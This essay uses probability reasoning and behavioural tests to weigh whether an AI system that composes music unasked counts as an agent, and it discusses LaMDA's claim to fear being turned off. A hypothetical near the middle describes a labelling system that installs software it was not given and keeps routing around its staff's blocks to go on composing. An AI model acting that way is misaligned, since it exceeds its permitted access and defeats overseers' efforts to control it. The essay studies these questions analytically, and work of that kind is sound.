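Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) opens with a test in which language models were asked to name a film from a row of emojis. The simplest models gave surreal answers and those of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, but the most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. The test was one of 204 tasks in the BIG-Bench collection.

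Suppose that each task has a 1% chance of showing a surprising jump for ordinary reasons, and that the tasks are independent. Then

chance of at least one surprising jump = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁴ ≈ 87%

An ordinary system tested on all 204 tasks would produce about two surprising results on average, and it would have an 87% chance of producing at least one. A developer who announces only the most surprising result will therefore usually have something to announce. Even if an agent were certain to produce such a result, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.87, or 1.15, which would raise a starting probability of 1% to slightly over 1.1%.

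Real tasks aren't independent, because a model that improves at one kind of arithmetic often improves at another. If the 204 tasks formed 20 groups whose tasks always jumped together, the chance of at least one surprise would be only 18%. But 1% per task may be much too low. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, performance on most of the tasks improved smoothly, but Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks as emergent, about a third of the collection, including the emoji one. Some of those jumps may come from the scoring.

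Nobody listed tasks for the image recognizer beforehand. Its staff would have been just as surprised if it had played chess, written verse or forecast the weather, so composing is one of a large and unknown number of possible surprises. Researchers can correct for this by naming the ability first and then testing for it again in a separately trained copy. The chance that one named task jumps by luck is 1%, not 87%. A successful repeat would make luck a poor explanation, but it wouldn't rule out a cause that affects both copies, such as music in their training data.

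### A machine that says it wanted to compose

If the system can talk, it may say when asked that it composed because it wanted to. That answer may not be good evidence, though it normally would be from a person. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch explained why in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which York University's news site, YFile (2023), also carried.

Their example is LaMDA, a Google language model whose replies to the engineer Blake Lemoine included a claim that it had a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine came to believe it was sentient, meaning able to feel, and in 2022 he leaked the transcript. Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and fired him for violating its data security policies.

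Andrews and Birch point out that LaMDA's training data contained a great deal of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. A system without feelings can use such data to produce behaviour that persuades people it has them. This gaming problem, as they call it, doesn't require any intention to deceive. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch says that a researcher who sees signs of feeling in a mouse, unlike one studying a language model, need not worry that the mouse has learned what humans find persuasive.

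The same argument applies to wanting. In many published interviews, composers explain why they had to write something. Suppose, for illustration, that a language model with a musical goal would say "I wanted to compose" 90% of the time when asked, and a model without one would say it 85% of the time. The ratio is 1.06, so that answer would raise a 1% probability that the model has such a goal to about 1.06%.

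Andrews and Birch think that even a model's unprompted claim to have feelings would be poor evidence that it does, partly because their own essay would soon be in the training data of such models. They imagine a model that refuses to write an advertisement for a soldering iron because it would rather convince the user that it has feelings. Facial expressions can be poor evidence too. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that looks pained when a trainee doctor presses too hard, but it only converts pressure into a programmed facial expression.

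*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) recommends looking inside the system, treating behaviour cautiously, and requiring several kinds of evidence that agree, though it acknowledges that these steps don't fully solve the problem. Agreement helps only if the kinds of evidence are independent. Three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 27 and raise a probability of 1% to 21%. If all three came from the same interviews in the training data, they would count as one sign at most, and the probability would be about 3%.

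Another remedy is to study choices instead of statements. Scientific American describes a study, co-authored by Birch, that took its approach from experiments on hermit crabs, in which researchers gave the crabs electric shocks of different voltages and recorded what it took to make them leave their shells. An investigator could test what the composing system will give up to compose. A language model might still copy the choices that people make in stories, so she should use penalties and rewards that are unlikely to appear in its training data.

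The gaming problem is less serious for agency than for feelings, at least if agency means pursuing a goal effectively. The robotic patient can look pained without being in pain. But a system that keeps finding new ways to get its music played, despite obstacles that none of its training data described, is actually pursuing a goal. It might have learned to do this from stories about stubborn machines, which would explain where the goal came from, but it would still be pursuing it.

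### Three versions of the recognizer

"An image recognizer composed music" could describe three different systems. The first is a classifier with a fixed list of labels, and someone plays the labels as notes. The second is a general model that people use mainly to recognize pictures but that also composes when asked. The third obtains the means to compose without being asked, and persists when people obstruct it. The table gives a plausible set of findings for each.

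| Check | Labels played as notes | General model, when asked | Composes unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the ability jump? | No, but nobody had played the labels before | Perhaps, if saved copies change abruptly | Perhaps, but its conduct matters more |
| What did people supply? | The pictures and a note for each label | The request, and perhaps the choice of the best tune | Access to software, but no order to use it for music |
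| Was music in the training data? | None found | Probably, as written tunes | Probably, along with guides to music software |
| What changed inside? | Nothing | It learned patterns that help it continue a tune | It also keeps a record of which methods worked |
| Does it pursue a goal? | No | Only the one in the request | Yes, by routes nobody planned |
| Is the music creative? | Perhaps, but mostly through the decoder | It may be new, surprising and valuable | It may be, whether or not the goal is real |

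The classifier isn't an agent on any account that requires goals, and playing its labels as notes gives no reason to think otherwise. The labels can determine only a small part of a melody, so whoever chose the pictures and the notes probably composed most of it.

Our view of who composed the music could change without changing our view of whether the classifier has agency. Suppose somebody chose the notes for each label in advance and fed in frames from a film that cuts between a kitchen and a beach. The tune might alternate between two phrases, and listeners might prefer it to one made from shuffled labels. The classifier would then have contributed to the music by recognizing the two scenes. But the alternation would come from the film's editor, and the classifier would still only be labelling pictures.

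The general model can compose, and its music isn't a trick just because someone asked for it. But the music is almost no evidence that the model has goals of its own, because a general model can write a tune on request with or without them. If models with and without such goals would both do so 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that language models have no drive of their own. It says they prefer some reactions to others, but each reaction depends only on the input, and a prompt can't threaten or support the model's continued existence. This argument fits a model that waits for a request. It is less convincing as a general proof that such systems can't pursue goals, because a harness can feed a model's own notes back to it and keep it running for days. Someone who suspects that the general model is an agent should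 therefore examine what it does over a long period. The model has a real ability to compose, but nobody has yet shown that it has a musical goal.

Suppose a company sets a system to label an archive of photographs overnight. In the morning the staff find that it has installed a synthesizer program and written a sonata, though no one asked it to. They remove the program, and the next night the system writes a simple synthesizer of its own. They block it from saving sound files, and it produces a printable score instead.

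The staff should first check whether the music is a side effect of the job they assigned. If the system gets a higher score for every file it adds to the archive, a sonata may just be an easy way to make files. In that case it is pursuing the higher score, and it should stop composing if it has a quicker way to make files. The staff may also have forgotten an instruction they wrote, such as "make the archive enjoyable".

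The disputed claim is that the system pursues music although nobody assigned it that goal. Suppose that claim starts at a probability of 1%. That figure would be much too low for the broader claim that the system pursues any goal at all, since a system built to plan and use tools may well pursue the goals people assign it. One successful experiment with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the probability of the disputed claim to about 34%, and a second, fully independent one would raise it to about 96%. Real experiments on the same system share some weaknesses, so the second should count for less than that.

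If the system passed unfamiliar versions of all the intervention tests, and the staff had ruled out an assigned goal, it would reasonably count as an agent in the behavioural senses those tests cover, though not by the strict biological standard. The case for this conclusion would be just as strong if the system had learned to compose gradually over several years.

### If nobody can explain the music

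Suppose that competent outsiders have full access to the recognizer for a year and find no measurement error, no human help, no music in the data and no mechanism they understand. The system doesn't talk or resist anyone, so there is no other evidence of a goal. Someone could still make a serious argument for agency from what remains unexplained.

Suppose that before the investigation there was a 1% chance that agency was responsible, a 95% chance that one of the known ordinary explanations was, and a 4% chance that the cause was an ordinary one nobody had thought of. The outsiders then rule out all the known explanations. If agency and the unknown causes account for the music equally well, the probability of agency becomes

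1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

On these figures, elimination has made agency 20 times as probable. The defender can add that people attribute goals to one another every day, even though they can't explain how a brain works.

The 4% is the weak point because it is a guess about how many explanations people have missed. Researchers used a public collection of photographs for years before anyone noticed that a copyright tag was helping a classifier find horses. If the starting chance of an unknown ordinary cause was 20%, and the chance of a known one was 79%, the same elimination leaves the chance of agency below 5%.

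Agency also doesn't account for the music as well as the calculation assumes. Wanting to speak Bengali doesn't enable anyone to speak it. Similarly, a desire to compose might explain why a recognizer used a musical skill, but not how a network trained on photographs had acquired one. The source of the skill would still need explaining whether or not the recognizer is an agent. The finding mainly shows the outsiders' own ignorance, as would a pass on the Lovelace test.

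The comparison with other people fails for a related reason. We attribute goals to people because they do things like look for another shop when the first one is closed, not because their brains are mysterious. In this example, nobody has seen the recognizer do anything similar.

When Orseau and colleagues' triangle moved at random, neither description predicted its path well, and the program gave "device" a probability of 92%. That figure depends on how the researchers defined the two groups, so it doesn't prove that unexplained things are usually devices. But it does show that behaviour can be very hard to explain and still not favour agency. Behaviour favours agency only when an agent would be more likely than a device to produce it.

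### The cost of each mistake

Someone who wrongly calls the recognizer an agent may stop looking for the fault that caused the music. Its developer could also avoid responsibility by saying that the machine made its own decision. Missing a real agent could be worse, because staff might leave it connected to other systems while it pursued a goal that nobody had examined.

These costs can help to decide what to do before anyone is certain. A precaution is worth taking if

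probability of agency > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of missing an agent)

Suppose that taking the system offline for a week costs $10,000, and that leaving a real agent connected would do $1 million of damage on average. The staff should then take the system offline if the probability that it is an agent is above about 1%. A jump that has survived every check meets this threshold, since it raised the probability to 2.9% in the illustration. For giving the system legal rights, the threshold is 50% if doing so wrongly would be as harmful as wrongly refusing, so even the 34% from a successful goal experiment would be too low.

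People often infer consciousness from agency, although goal pursuit alone doesn't establish it. That inference would make both mistakes more serious. Chandaria and colleagues warn that wrongly treating an AI system as conscious could divert resources from people and animals, and could make the system harder to control if people came to think that close monitoring or deceptive tests were wrong. Failing to recognize a conscious system could allow suffering on a very large scale, because developers can copy such systems and run them quickly.

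The two kinds of caution can conflict. Taking the system offline is an easy precaution if it might be a dangerous agent, but doing so could harm it if it also has feelings. Saving a complete copy before disconnecting the system would reduce the conflict, because the staff could restart it later.

People may also become attached to a machine that seems to want things, even if they know it doesn't. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* suggests training users, having models step out of character, and encouraging people to think of a model as playing a role. It argues that these measures might help a little to stop people inferring consciousness from the impression of a companion, but that they wouldn't solve the problem if it is as bad as Birch fears, and that government regulation may be necessary. It adds that the impression could harm users even if nobody inferred consciousness from it. Visitors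 to the composing system could read the investigators' findings on a notice beside the speaker.

That notice would need a date and a version number, because a verdict on the system that wrote the sonata might not apply to its replacement. *When Should We Protect AI?* recommends treating a major update as potentially creating a different subject that needs a new assessment.
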